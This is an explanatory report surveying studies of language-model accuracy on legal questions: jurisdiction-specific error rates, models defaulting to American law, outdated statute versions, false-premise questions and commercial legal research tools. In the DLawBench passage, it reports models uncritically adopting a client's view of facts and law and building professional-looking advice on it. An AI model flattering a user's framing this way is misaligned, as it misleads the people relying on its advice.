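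The model made a minor error when asked about a Los Angeles tenant who was still waiting to get a deposit back after 45 days. It gave the correct deadline of 21 days but cited subsection (g)(1) of section 1950.5 of the California Civil Code, when the rule is in (h)(1).

A major error came from a question about a defendant in Sydney who was thinking of fleeing before the final court date. The model answered that the court could decide the case without the defendant and issue an arrest warrant, citing section 176(1) of a New South Wales statute on the administration of sentences. That section lets offenders apply to the Supreme Court if they believe the parole authority revoked their order because of false information, not if they miss a trial.

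The table gives the error rates in percent. The last column leaves out the answers in which the model named no law.

| City | All errors | Major errors | All errors, where the model cited a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45 | 24 | 50 |
| London | 55 | 37 | 61 |
| Sydney | 61 | 46 | 68 |

The differences between the cities are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). For GPT-4o the gap was mostly in major errors, which appeared in 13% of its answers for Los Angeles, 40% for London and 38% for Sydney.

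The last column also matters for comparing models. Gemini gave 75 of the 86 "no law" answers, which are counted as error-free in the published error rates without any check on whether a law applied. The three models have similar published error rates, from 52% to 56%. Among answers that cited a law, Gemini was wrong 71% of the time, Claude 56% and GPT-4o 54%.

These rates cover only the cited law and its summary, because the lawyers did not grade the advice. For example, one answer counted as an error even though it would have given the tenant in Los Angeles the right deadline. The models are also two years old, so the differences between places are more informative than the rates themselves.

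### Where Sydney falls behind

The gap between the cities depends heavily on the subject. Each figure below is the percentage of 75 answers that contained an error, with the percentage that contained a major error in brackets.

| Subject | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 55 (29) | 61 (41) | 79 (61) |
| Crime and traffic | 41 (11) | 55 (37) | 68 (52) |
| Family | 43 (28) | 55 (37) | 56 (37) |
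| Employment | 43 (28) | 48 (33) | 41 (33) |

Most Australian employment and family law is federal, while New South Wales makes its own tenancy law and most of its crime and traffic law. The models did about as well on employment questions for Sydney as for Los Angeles, but they did 24 points worse for Sydney on housing and 27 points worse on crime and traffic. They cited the federal Fair Work Act 33 times and made errors in 39% of those answers. They cited the state's Residential Tenancies Act 32 times and never summarised it entirely correctly.

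Curran and colleagues suggest that larger jurisdictions produce more web pages about their law, noting that California has 39 million people and New South Wales 8 million. Population cannot be the whole explanation, because England and Wales together have more people than California, yet results were worse for London than for Los Angeles.

How a place organises its law may also matter. The models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles, mostly California's large codes, but 62 for Sydney and 78 for London, where a family dispute can involve several separate acts. The choice of problems may also have favoured Los Angeles, because they came from a forum with many American users and may fit American law better.

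### Chinese, Californian and German law on identical facts

In *CrossLex*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to newer models and to countries with different languages. They identified 55 legal issues that arise in China, California and Germany and wrote seven sets of facts for each. In one, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China the contract may depend on the guardian's approval, in California the minor may be able to cancel it, and in Germany it may need a parent's consent before or after the purchase.

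The 6,149 questions fall into three tasks. In the single-country task, the model must choose the right conclusion under one named law. In the combination task, it must choose the option that lists the right conclusions for all three places. In the matching task, it must assign a conclusion from a pool to each place. The table shows the results in percent. The citation score is the F1 for the laws that the model cited in the single-country task.

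| Model | China | California | Germany | Citation score | Combination | Matching, all three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 60.0 | 98.1 | 43.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 97.4 | 60.6 | 98.7 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 46.1 | 99.1 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.5 | 60.6 | 99.6 | 71.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.1 | 85.7 | 72.7 | 55.0 | 86.6 | 30.4 |
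| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 97.4 | 96.1 | 52.2 | 97.0 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.8 | 89.6 | 57.1 | 50.3 | 89.2 | 12.1 |

When the place was named, the strongest models almost always chose the right conclusion, but the laws they cited often didn't match the reference. On German law, Gemini usually gave the right result but often cited the wrong paragraph of the code. Search software that supplied relevant laws only slightly improved scores on the measure that combines the answer with its citations.

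The near-perfect scores are weak evidence of how much German or Chinese law the models know. Yang and colleagues kept a question only if GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro all agreed on the answer and cited acceptable sources. This removed most questions that were hard for leading models before legal reviewers checked the rest.

In the matching task, models often matched a correct conclusion to the wrong jurisdiction. Llama 3.3 matched the Californian conclusion correctly 77.8% of the time, the German one 66.0% and the Chinese one 42.4%. Qwen3.7-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had a perfect score on China in the single-country task, but in the matching task it did worst on China (79.5%) and best on Germany (94.4%). Claude's accuracy varied least, at 91.8% for China and about 95% for California and Germany.

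GPT-5.6 and Gemini may have scored low on matching for reasons other than confusing the countries' laws. GPT-5.6 placed each country's conclusion correctly about half the time. If those errors were independent, it would have got all three right on about 11% of questions, but it did so on 43.7%, so it tended to get either all three right or all three wrong. A model that confused only two countries would still place the third correctly, so a misread instruction or a badly formatted answer is at least as likely an explanation. Claude's result shows that a current model can keep the three systems apart on these questions.

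### Tests from smaller legal systems

Researchers who know the local law have built separate tests for Switzerland, Colombia and Taiwan. For the Swiss test, Fan and colleagues collected 340 University of Zurich exams from 2016 to 2023, covering Swiss, European and international law. Three AI graders marked the essay answers, and the researchers checked that the graders' marks matched those of legal experts about as closely as the experts' marks matched one another. GPT-5 scored highest, with 70.2 out of 100. On multiple-choice questions with 16 options, where guessing would score about 6%, GPT-5.2 got 52.5% right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 52.4%. Models did worse on Swiss law than on international or general questions.

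For Colombian law, the form of the question made an even larger difference. Manrique and colleagues wrote 1,042 questions in ten areas of law and put them to 15 models without internet access. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. When the models had to write their own answers, no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for correctness.

The 0.45 score measures how closely the facts and meaning of an answer match an expert's reference answer. It is not the percentage of correct answers, because a sound answer that covers different points loses marks. In a sample of 323 answers, human reviewers found fewer than half (41.8%) useful to a practising lawyer, while a separate AI grader accepted only 8.8%. The human figure is a fairer guide.

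The choice of model mattered most for citations. GPT-5.4 cited the correct norm 90.3% of the time, compared with 23.1% for Nvidia's Nemotron 49B. GPT-5.4 also graded the answers, but a comparison with human scores showed that it graded its own answers more harshly than those of other models.

Seven of the ten hardest written questions asked for an exact fact, such as which magistrate wrote a ruling. Four of them asked for an article number in the same 2022 statute on conciliation, the settlement of disputes out of court.

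*TW-LegalBench* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 16,493 multiple-choice questions from Taiwan's official exams for lawyers, police officers, civil servants and other professions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 81.0%. It scored 89.4% on constitutional law, which has few provisions, and 78.1% on administrative law, which has many obscure statutes that change often. All 13 models got the same 290 questions wrong. These questions covered 149 statutes, most of them little known, such as the law that organises the National Palace Museum.

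Chen and colleagues also gave the models the facts of 535 criminal cases and asked which provisions applied. Claude's citations matched the court's 5.7% of the time. The comparison seems to have included paragraph and item numbers, so a model could probably name the right article and still be marked wrong.

### Separating language, public text and complexity

A model may do worse on a country's law because it handles the country's language less well, because it has seen less text about that law, or because the law itself is harder. Most comparisons between countries change all three at once. The table shows which of these causes each study design can isolate.

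| Study | What stays the same | What it can isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Curran and colleagues | The problem and the language | The effect of place, without its cause |
| Yang and colleagues | The facts | The effect of place, without its cause |
| Fan and colleagues | The university | Neither language nor law, since the German and English exams differ |
| Chen and colleagues, translated questions | The question and the law | Language |
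| Alrajeh | The question, in two languages, for two similar laws | Language, and to some extent the amount of text |

#### Language

In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) tested language models on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), one of the most discussed laws on the web, and Saudi Arabia's much newer Personal Data Protection Law. The test had 60 questions on each law, each in Arabic and English. Many asked which article governs a subject, such as sending personal data abroad. Three freely available models named the right article 94% to 100% of the time for the GDPR, but 7% to 40% of the time for the Saudi law.

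The language of the question made no consistent difference. One model did better in Arabic and two in English, all by margins small enough to be chance. Alrajeh collected only 372 of the 720 planned answers, including 55 from Gemini 2.5 Flash, because of usage limits on the free services, but the gap in performance between the laws is far too large for the missing answers to explain.

Chen and colleagues found much the same when they translated the 2024 Taiwanese exam questions into English and gave them to GPT-4o. Average accuracy hardly changed, but it rose for some laws, including one on officials' declarations of property that draws on an American ethics statute, and fell in areas with local numerical thresholds, such as tax and disability rights. English wording may lead the model to draw more on American law, which helps only where the local rule is similar.

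These results cover Arabic and Chinese, which are both widely written, so language may matter more for less widely written ones. Language also matters when the user names no country. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) reports that the model then infers one partly from the language.

#### The amount of public text

Alrajeh's comparison is also good evidence that the amount of training text matters. The Saudi law and the GDPR both regulate consent, data breaches and transfers abroad, but the Saudi law is shorter, with 43 articles against the GDPR's 99. If complexity were the main problem, the models should have done better on the Saudi law.

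The Taiwanese results support the same conclusion. Llama-Taiwan 70B, which has extra training on Taiwanese material, scored 63.4% on the multiple-choice questions, while Llama 3.1 405B, a general model almost six times its size, scored 60.5%. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-Taiwan matched the courts' citations 9.9% of the time, more often than any other model, although it got fewer than half of the multiple-choice questions right. Chen and colleagues think it had memorised court judgments.

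A model can also answer a question about a smaller country's law with a larger country's law, much as it can give the Illinois deposit deadline instead of Evanston's. The law firm Allens, which has tested models on Australian law since 2024, calls this "cross-jurisdiction infection" and found that it persisted in newer models. Linklaters, another law firm, likewise reports that answers on Australian law drew on analysis from larger jurisdictions with similar but different laws.

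A reader may not be able to tell from the citation that a model has drawn on another country's law. In Alrajeh's test, some questions were about rights that appear in the GDPR but not in the Saudi law. None of the 15 answers that could have borrowed the GDPR's article number did so. The invented citations were to plausible articles of the Saudi law, and 40% of the wrong citations on answerable questions were within three articles of the right one.

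#### Complexity

The effect of complexity is the hardest to isolate, because complicated areas of law often have little public text as well. Administrative law was among the models' weakest areas in both Colombia and Taiwan, and it has many short-lived rules that are hard to apply and have little written about them.

Some errors do seem to come from the structure of the law. Saudi Arabia's data law leaves deadlines, including the 72 hours for reporting a data breach, to separate regulations. Alrajeh asked models which article of the law itself sets such a deadline. None does, but the models named an article in six of nine responses. A user who asks about a deadline in a system like this needs to check the regulations as well as the statute.

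Models can also do badly on a well-known law. One Taiwanese question concerns a father who gives one son 1.5 million Taiwan dollars to study abroad and the other the same amount to open a shop, then dies leaving 3 million. Under the Civil Code, the gift for the shop counts as an advance on the inheritance, so the sons divide a total of 4.5 million and each son's share is 2.25 million. The student receives all of his share in cash, and the shopkeeper receives the remaining 0.75 million. All 13 models got this wrong, and 11 split the cash equally.

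Putting the correct legal text in the prompt isolates complexity better. Any errors that remain come from reading or applying the law, as when GPT-4o mini got eviction questions wrong even with the correct statute. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai law, supplying legal text raised scores by 0.8 to 2.4 points out of 10. None of the comparisons between countries included this step. Yang and colleagues came closest, but their search software could return the wrong law, so their results don't separate search errors from reading errors.

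## Stating the jurisdiction, the date and the facts

In the comparisons between countries, each model was told which country's law to apply. An ordinary user may leave that out, forget to say when the events happened, or include a mistake about the law in the question. Any of these can lead to a wrong answer even when the model can state the right rule.

### Questions that name no country

For *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, two researchers at Brown University wrote 60 short prompts on matters that governments regulate, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage". The prompts named no country, statute or agency. The researchers gave each prompt to seven models in both English and Mandarin Chinese. Four models came from American companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese companies (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3.5-9B and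 Qwen3-8B).

Each model answered under three conditions: with no added instruction, with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and with an instruction to give only its best answer. This produced 2,520 answers. A bilingual annotator, who could not see which model had written each answer, recorded which country's institutions the answer described. A second person labelled 150 of the answers and chose the same label for 83% of them.

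The table combines the results for all seven models, in percent of answers.

| Instruction and language | United States | China | Another country | Several countries | General principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, English | 24 | 4 | 1 | 46 | 25 |
| None, Chinese | 1 | 51 | 0 | 12 | 36 |
| One answer only, English | 75 | 1 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| One answer only, Chinese | 2 | 53 | 1 | 0 | 43 |

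The language of the prompt mattered far more than where the developer was based. Models from American companies described American institutions in fewer than 1% of their answers to Chinese prompts. A Chinese speaker in Chicago who asks about unemployment insurance in Chinese is therefore much more likely to get an answer about China's scheme than about the one that covers them.

When asked in English with no added instruction, models usually avoided choosing a country by comparing several or keeping to general principles. When told to give one answer, they mostly stopped doing this, and three-quarters of the answers described American law. Telling them to be helpful and concise had little effect. A user who types "just give me the number" without naming a place is therefore asking the model to pick a country.

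The prompts were bare phrases. Real questions often contain clues such as a currency or the name of an agency, so these rates probably overstate how often the problem occurs in practice. The researchers did not check whether the answers were correct for the country they described, but they cite a report in *CanadianSME* that accountants in the 2026 tax season were correcting AI guidance that had applied American rules to Canadian taxpayers.

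*WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for the same habit, using 3,077 English questions that people had typed into chatbots. An answer failed if it presented American agencies, laws or dollar amounts as the norm, without a warning, when the question gave no sign of a place. One user asked whether government agencies hire trainee appraisers, and the answer listed the Internal Revenue Service, the Army Corps of Engineers and other American employers.

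The failure rate was 9.1% without web search and 13.1% with it. Most of the increase came from Claude, whose rate doubled to about 21%, while Gemini's fell. Using web search therefore does not replace stating the jurisdiction.

These figures are weak evidence about legal questions. Only 8% of the questions concerned law, and the paper gives no separate rate for them. Many of the other questions, such as those on nutrition, have much the same answer everywhere, so the rate for law could be higher. Two human annotators also agreed poorly on what counted as an American default, with a kappa of 0.40 even after discussing their disagreements.

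The Brown researchers recommend that a chatbot ask for the location, or at least say at the start of its answer which country it is describing. They acknowledge that constant requests for clarification would annoy people. A user can avoid the problem by naming the place in the question.

A question about niche law should name the smallest place that makes its own rules on the subject (for housing, usually the city), along with the state and the country. The audit recorded only countries, so it would have counted an answer that gave an Evanston tenant Chicago's deadline as American, without recording that the deadline was for the wrong city.

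### Law that has changed

A model has no information about law made after its training cutoff, the date its training text ends, unless it can search or the user supplies the text. If a rule has changed since then, the model will usually describe the old one in the present tense.

In 1984 the Supreme Court held in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* that courts should accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* on June 28, 2024. OpenAI's o3, whose training text ended the month before, had no information about the ruling when it took the University of Maryland's administrative law exam in spring 2025. It got a B, the lowest of its eight grades, and the professors attribute that grade to the cutoff, according to TaxProf Blog.

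*Chevron* was one of the most famous cases in American administrative law, so obscurity did not cause this error. A student who checked only whether the case existed would have found it at once, along with thousands of later decisions that followed it.

The professors planned to give the model any relevant new cases in later experiments. But supplying everything available may not help. On another exam, they gave o3 the professor's full class notes, about 70,000 words, and it did slightly worse, TaxProf Blog reports. This single result suggests that it is better to paste in the new decision without the rest of the course material.

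#### What the wrong version costs

*NitiBench+* measures how a model's answers change when it reads the right section of a statute in the wrong version. Its 1,670 cases come from decisions of three Thai courts. For each case, the researchers stored two versions of the sections the court relied on, one in force on the day of the decision and one current on September 1, 2026. Thirteen open models answered with each version, and three AI judges marked the answers from 0 to 10 on the scale that Thai bar examiners use.

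In one case, a woman died without a husband, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The court refused the claim in 2014 because the statute did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. A language model agreed with the court when given the older text, but concluded that the sister was entitled to the money when given the newer one.

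The table shows how many points the models lost, on average, by reading today's text.

| What had happened to the law since the decision | Cases | Points lost out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 487 | 0.01 |
| Amended, but only in wording | 331 | 0.00 |
| Amended, and the rule changed | 428 | 0.45 |
| Repealed | 424 | 0.79 |

The average loss across all the amended cases was 0.25 points. Repeal caused the largest loss because the current statute book has no provision left for the model to read.

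A user who compares two versions of a law can't judge the importance of a change by its length. Thailand's Bankruptcy Act once said that "the two preceding sections" did not affect buyers who had acquired property in good faith. In 1999 the legislature replaced those words with "Section 115", and good-faith buyers lost their protection under Section 114. A longer rewrite of another provision might change only the style.

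Most of the lost points came from weaker reasoning. In cases on repealed law, the models reached the court's verdict 58.4% of the time with the right version of the text and 53.9% with the current one. The citations hardly changed, since a model can cite the correct section number while relying on words the section did not contain at the time. Checking that a cited section exists would not catch this mistake.

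Having the legal text at all helped the models more than having the right version of it. The thirteen models averaged 2.0 points from memory, 3.2 with today's text of the relevant sections and 3.5 with the text in force at the time. These gains are larger than a user should expect from a search, because the researchers gave the models exactly the sections the court had used.

The best commercial models have much less need to be given the text of the law. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 from memory on a 500-case subset and 8.04 with the right sections, and it invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited from memory. The researchers did not test commercial models on outdated text. Among the open models, the stronger ones generally lost more points when given the wrong version, up to 1.35 on repealed law, apparently because they relied more on the text they were given. A more capable model may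 therefore be little safer when working from an old copy of an ordinance.

Molfetta and colleagues found a similar pattern with European Union law. They gave models legal texts with altered details, such as an effective date or the territory a rule covered. Although the prompt allowed the models to disregard text that seemed misleading, they trusted the altered versions too readily, and larger models did so more.

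#### What stating the date can do

Every prompt in the Thai experiment gave the date of the court's decision, but the models still lost points when the legal text was outdated. The researchers recommend that legal search systems keep repealed provisions and filter the law by date, instead of leaving this to the prompt.

The date is still worth including. If a tenant writes "I moved out in December 2023", that may prompt the model to account for the change Illinois made to its deposit statute the following month. The date also lets the reader check whether the events happened near or after the model's training cutoff.

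The dates of the events matter as well as today's date, because a new rule often applies only to later events. Which date governs can itself be a legal question, so it is safest to list every date and ask which one determines the version of the law that applies.

### Questions with a false premise

A user may ask about something that never happened. In the study of court decisions described earlier, Dahl and colleagues tested this with two kinds of question. For 1,000 real Supreme Court cases and 1,000 real appeals cases, they asked about a dissent by a judge who had not written one. For 1,000 Supreme Court cases that the Court had never overruled, they asked what year it had overruled them. An answer counted as an error if the model supplied the information instead of rejecting the premise or declining to answer.

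The table gives the error rates in percent.

| False premise | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dissent in a Supreme Court case | 69 | 34 | 99 | 0 |
| A dissent in an appeals case | 84 | 41 | 98 | 2 |
| The overruling of a Supreme Court case | 53 | 82 | 100 | 3 |

GPT-4 was the most accurate of the four models on ordinary questions about cases, but when asked about dissents that didn't exist, it invented them about twice as often as GPT-3.5.

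Llama 2's near-perfect score on questions with false premises is misleading. Dahl and colleagues report that it often rejected a question by stating that the case or the judge did not exist, although both were real. They counted these replies as successes because the model had not accepted the false premise. When asked whether a real Supreme Court case existed, Llama 2 was wrong 30% of the time, and when first shown three worked examples it was wrong every time. When asked what year the Court had overruled a case, it was wrong for 97% of the cases that really had been overruled. A model that rejects nearly everything will pass any test made up only of false premises, so such a test needs matching questions whose premises are true.

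Nobody appears to have tested models from 2025 or 2026 on the dissent and overruling questions. The closest newer evidence concerns Islamic law, which is thinly covered in most training text. In *IslamicLegalBench*, Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 51 questions with false premises. Six models accepted more than 40% of them, and the worst accepted 86%. OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 did best, accepting roughly 18% to 25%.

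With only 51 questions, small differences between models mean little, but models that did better on the rest of the benchmark clearly accepted fewer false premises (r = −0.87). A model needs to know the rule to notice that a question misstates it, so a mistaken premise is most dangerous in niche law, where models know least. Showing the models worked examples before the question raised acceptance by 3.5 percentage points, or about 16 of 459 answers, so there is no sign that examples help.

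A person's account of their own dispute can also contain false premises. *DLawBench* (2026) tests models in the role of a lawyer talking to a client and compares their advice with the court record. Models often adopted the client's view of the facts and the law without checking it, then used real legal knowledge to support it. The problem is hard for the client to notice because the advice can look professional and address everything they raised.

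Users can avoid this by asking whether something is true before asking about its details. For example, "What did Justice Kagan say in dissent?" assumes that she dissented, whereas "Did any judge dissent, and if so, who?" allows the answer "no". A user who has heard that a case is no longer good law can ask for its current status. A user describing a dispute can include the facts that help the other side and label any opinions as such.

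### One question rewritten

Suppose a tenant returned the keys to a flat in Evanston on November 9, 2026, and has still not received the deposit by December 5. The tenant has heard of a 45-day rule and types:

"My landlord has 45 days to return my deposit. What can I do if it doesn't arrive by then? Just give me one answer."

The tenant gives no place or date, states the wrong deadline as a fact and asks the model not to mention alternatives. A model that accepts that deadline will tell the tenant what to do after December 24, but under Evanston's 21-day rule the deadline passed on November 30.

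The tenant can repair the question in six steps.

| Change | New wording | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Name the city, state and country | "I rented a flat in Evanston, Illinois, USA." | Another country's law, or Chicago's |
| Give the dates | "I returned the keys on November 9, 2026. Today is December 5." | An outdated version, or a miscounted deadline |
| Turn the premise into a question | "How long does the landlord have to return the deposit?" | Advice built on the 45-day rule |
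| Describe the facts neutrally | "The building has three units. The landlord says I stained the carpet. I think it is normal wear. I have received no itemised list." | Advice that treats the tenant's opinion as settled, or misses a rule for small buildings |
| Allow more than one answer, and doubt | "If several laws could apply, explain which one governs. Tell me if you don't know." | A forced choice, or a guess |
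| Supply the law | "Here is the deposit section from the city's website, in the version in force since January 1, 2025." | Reliance on memory |

Nobody has tested these changes together. The evidence is strongest for supplying the text, with support from the Thai cases and the tests on American eviction law. In the study by El Hamdani and colleagues, letting a legal model say "I don't know" prevented many wrong answers. The advice to describe the facts neutrally is based on the findings on client consultations, but nobody has measured how much it helps.

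With the first five changes, the model still answers from memory. If its training text contained almost nothing about Evanston's ordinance, adding "Evanston" to the question cannot supply the missing rule. It may make a wrong answer more convincing, because the model can attach the city's name to the state's deadline and cite an invented section of the city code.

Rewording a question also can't give a model knowledge of an amendment made after its training cutoff. The tenant has to find the current ordinance and check its effective date, because a pasted copy from before 2025 could mislead the model, as the wrong versions did in the Thai experiment.

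The tenant may also leave out a fact without knowing that it matters, such as the number of units in the building or whether the landlord lives there. Ending the question with "Which other facts could change the answer?" may identify some of these facts, but only if the model knows the exceptions. If the dispute is about whether the stain is damage or normal wear, the outcome depends on evidence, such as photographs from the day the tenant moved in, and on how a judge views it.

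## Choosing between a model alone, web search and a legal database

The Evanston tenant can use a tool that searches for the ordinance. Chatbots such as ChatGPT can search the web before they answer, and LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, sell research tools that search their own collections of law. Either kind of search makes a model much more reliable than when it answers from memory. The gain is less certain for niche law, because the collection may not contain the right text.

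### From question to cited answer

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, describe how a research tool based on retrieval works:

1. The software turns the question into a search. It may look for matching keywords, or convert the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and look for passages with similar numbers.
2. It ranks the passages in its collection and keeps a handful.
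3. It puts those passages into the prompt along with the question.
4. The model writes an answer from them and cites its sources.

Newer tools are agents that read their first search results and then search again. A tool can go wrong on an obscure legal point in four ways. The examples below come from products that Magesh and colleagues tested in 2024.

| What goes wrong | How it could mislead the Evanston tenant | Example from 2024 |
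|---|---|---|
| The text is not in the collection | The tool has no town codes and answers from the state statute | Ask Practical Law AI, which searched only Thomson Reuters' own practice articles, gave incomplete answers to 62% of questions |
| The search misses the text | Pages about Chicago rank above the Evanston code | Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule on mistakes in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term |
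| The text is from the wrong place or time, or on the wrong law | The tool finds the Evanston code as it stood before 2025 | Asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, Lexis+ AI cited a case about tax court deadlines |
| The model misreads the text | It takes a rule on deposit interest for the rule on returning the deposit | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research reported the opposite of what the Supreme Court held in *Robers v. United States* |

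Most search software ranks passages by how closely they resemble the question, and a repealed rule or a neighbouring town's rule can resemble it as closely as the right one. A case that is still good law can also describe an obsolete rule. Lexis+ AI, for example, gave the "undue burden" test as the current standard for abortion laws and cited a real case that no court had overturned. That case was describing *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022, so checking whether the cited case was still good law would not have caught the error.

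Magesh and colleagues found a related problem in Westlaw's tool, which sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the software hid citations to cases that Westlaw flags as bad law but kept the statements based on them. A sentence without a citation therefore deserves more suspicion than the cited sentences around it.

### The Stanford test of 2024 products

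Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, put 202 questions to three commercial tools and, for comparison, to GPT-4 without search. They wrote or collected the questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not pick questions by their results. When the test began, a Thomson Reuters executive had recently said that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero", and LexisNexis was advertising "hallucination-free" citations.

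The questions were of four types:

- 80 were general research questions, some of them from bar exam practice material.
- 70 depended on the jurisdiction or the date, such as questions on which the federal circuits disagree.
- 22 had a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach a solar panel.
- 30 asked for a simple fact, such as who wrote an opinion.

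The researchers graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave correct information without a source. Another grader, who had only the written instructions, agreed with their grades on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers.

The table gives the results in percent. The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out the incomplete answers.

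| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 21 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 44 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19 | 62 | 17 | 47 |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same hallucination rate in the fourth column, but Practical Law reached that rate by not fully answering most questions. When it did answer fully, it was wrong nearly half the time.

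GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's review. The comparison may make the commercial tools' advantage look slightly larger than it is, because the researchers instructed GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

The tools also failed for different reasons. Poor search contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw, whose main problem was faulty reasoning about the text it had found (61%). A reader can catch faulty reasoning by opening the cited source, but a bad search is harder to notice because the reader can't tell from the answer that a better source exists.

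These rates are out of date, as the products changed even during the study. The researchers also deliberately chose hard questions, so the rates do not estimate how often a lawyer would have met an error in ordinary use. The test offers little guidance on local law. Hallucinations were slightly more common on questions about a particular jurisdiction or date than on general ones, but the first group combines questions on circuit splits, overruled cases and new developments. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind lawyers' reliance on AI, criticises the study for not separating results by jurisdiction or type of document.

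### Web search against specialised products

In July 2025, Vals AI tested ChatGPT with web search alongside three legal research products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. According to Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), law firms supplied 200 questions on US law, and lawyers at another firm answered the same questions without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy made up half the score, the quality of the sources 40% and presentation 10%.

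The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers 69%. On accuracy alone, the specialised products averaged 80%, ChatGPT scored 80% and the lawyers 71%, according to Legal Tech Monitor. These are averages of partial marks, so 80% does not mean that four answers in five were right. The lawyers probably lost some marks because their shorter answers left out points that the reference answers included.

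The specialised products scored 76% on sources, against ChatGPT's 70%. ChatGPT had better sources in only one category, questions that needed the latest information. The specialised products search closed collections, which exclude unreliable pages but can also miss very recent news.

Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction. ChatGPT was the only participant whose score did not drop. One of these questions asked how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application for financial assistance. The reference answer, current as of March 2025, listed Colorado, Maryland and New York, but Colorado's requirement ended on July 1. ChatGPT named two states whose laws were still in force, though it cited an article instead of the statutes. The specialised products missed some or all of the states, and none mentioned Colorado.

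When asked for the 2025–2026 limits on campaign contributions, the specialised products found the figures, while ChatGPT sent the user to the Federal Election Commission's website. Another question was whether Californian law gives a remedy when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed broker. The lawyers recognised this as a securities question and got full marks. Some of the AI products took it for a real estate question, and their scores ranged from 3% to 80%.

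Vals AI also found that when ChatGPT could not find a particular judgment or law, it reported this and then often answered from memory. The warning is useful to readers who notice it, because even an answer with citations can include passages written from memory, which are only as reliable as that memory.

The test probably understates the difficulty of niche questions, because each prompt named the law to search, as in "Search California primary law". Without that instruction, a tool would first have to work out, for example, that Evanston has its own ordinance. The results also leave out three large providers. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and vLex withdrew its product before publication, as the rules allowed.

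### How tools change people's work

Lawyers rarely hand in a tool's answer unedited, so the errors that remain after they have worked with it matter too. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 127 law students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan. The six assignments included drafting a persuasive letter and analysing a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. Students worked without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview (an early reasoning model with no legal database), or with vLex's Vincent AI (which searches legal sources).

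Students' work contained 11 hallucinations in total when they used o1-preview and 3 when they used Vincent AI, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025). An earlier version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports that students using Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as students without AI. The counts are small, and students could remove errors before handing in their work, so the trial does not measure how often either tool was wrong.

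Although o1-preview hallucinated more than Vincent AI, it also produced better analysis. On four of the six assignments, o1-preview raised the quality of the work by about 10% to 28% and Vincent AI by 8% to 15%. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, except that o1-preview improved accuracy when the assignment centred on a single document given to the students. A model without search may therefore be a good choice once the user has the right text, but not for finding it.

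Both tools saved time. In the published version, productivity rose by 50% to 130% on five of the six assignments. OpenAI and vLex gave the students free access to their products but did not fund the trial.

### Legal Research Bench

The most comprehensive test of current models on legal research is Legal Research Bench, by Vals AI, which has 413 questions on US federal and state law in eight areas. Fifteen practising attorneys wrote and reviewed the questions, spending about four hours on each (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, *Legal Research Bench*, 2026). The attorneys invented the facts so that a model could not have memorised the answers, and gave a date for the answer where the law might change.

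One public question is whether a Virginia trucking company can stop paying for two leased refrigerated trailers after the refrigeration fails and the manufacturer goes bankrupt. The trucking company chose the trailers from the manufacturer, and a finance company bought them and leased them to the trucking company. The trucking company must keep paying the finance company, because under Virginia's version of the Uniform Commercial Code the duty to pay in this kind of lease does not depend on whether the goods work.

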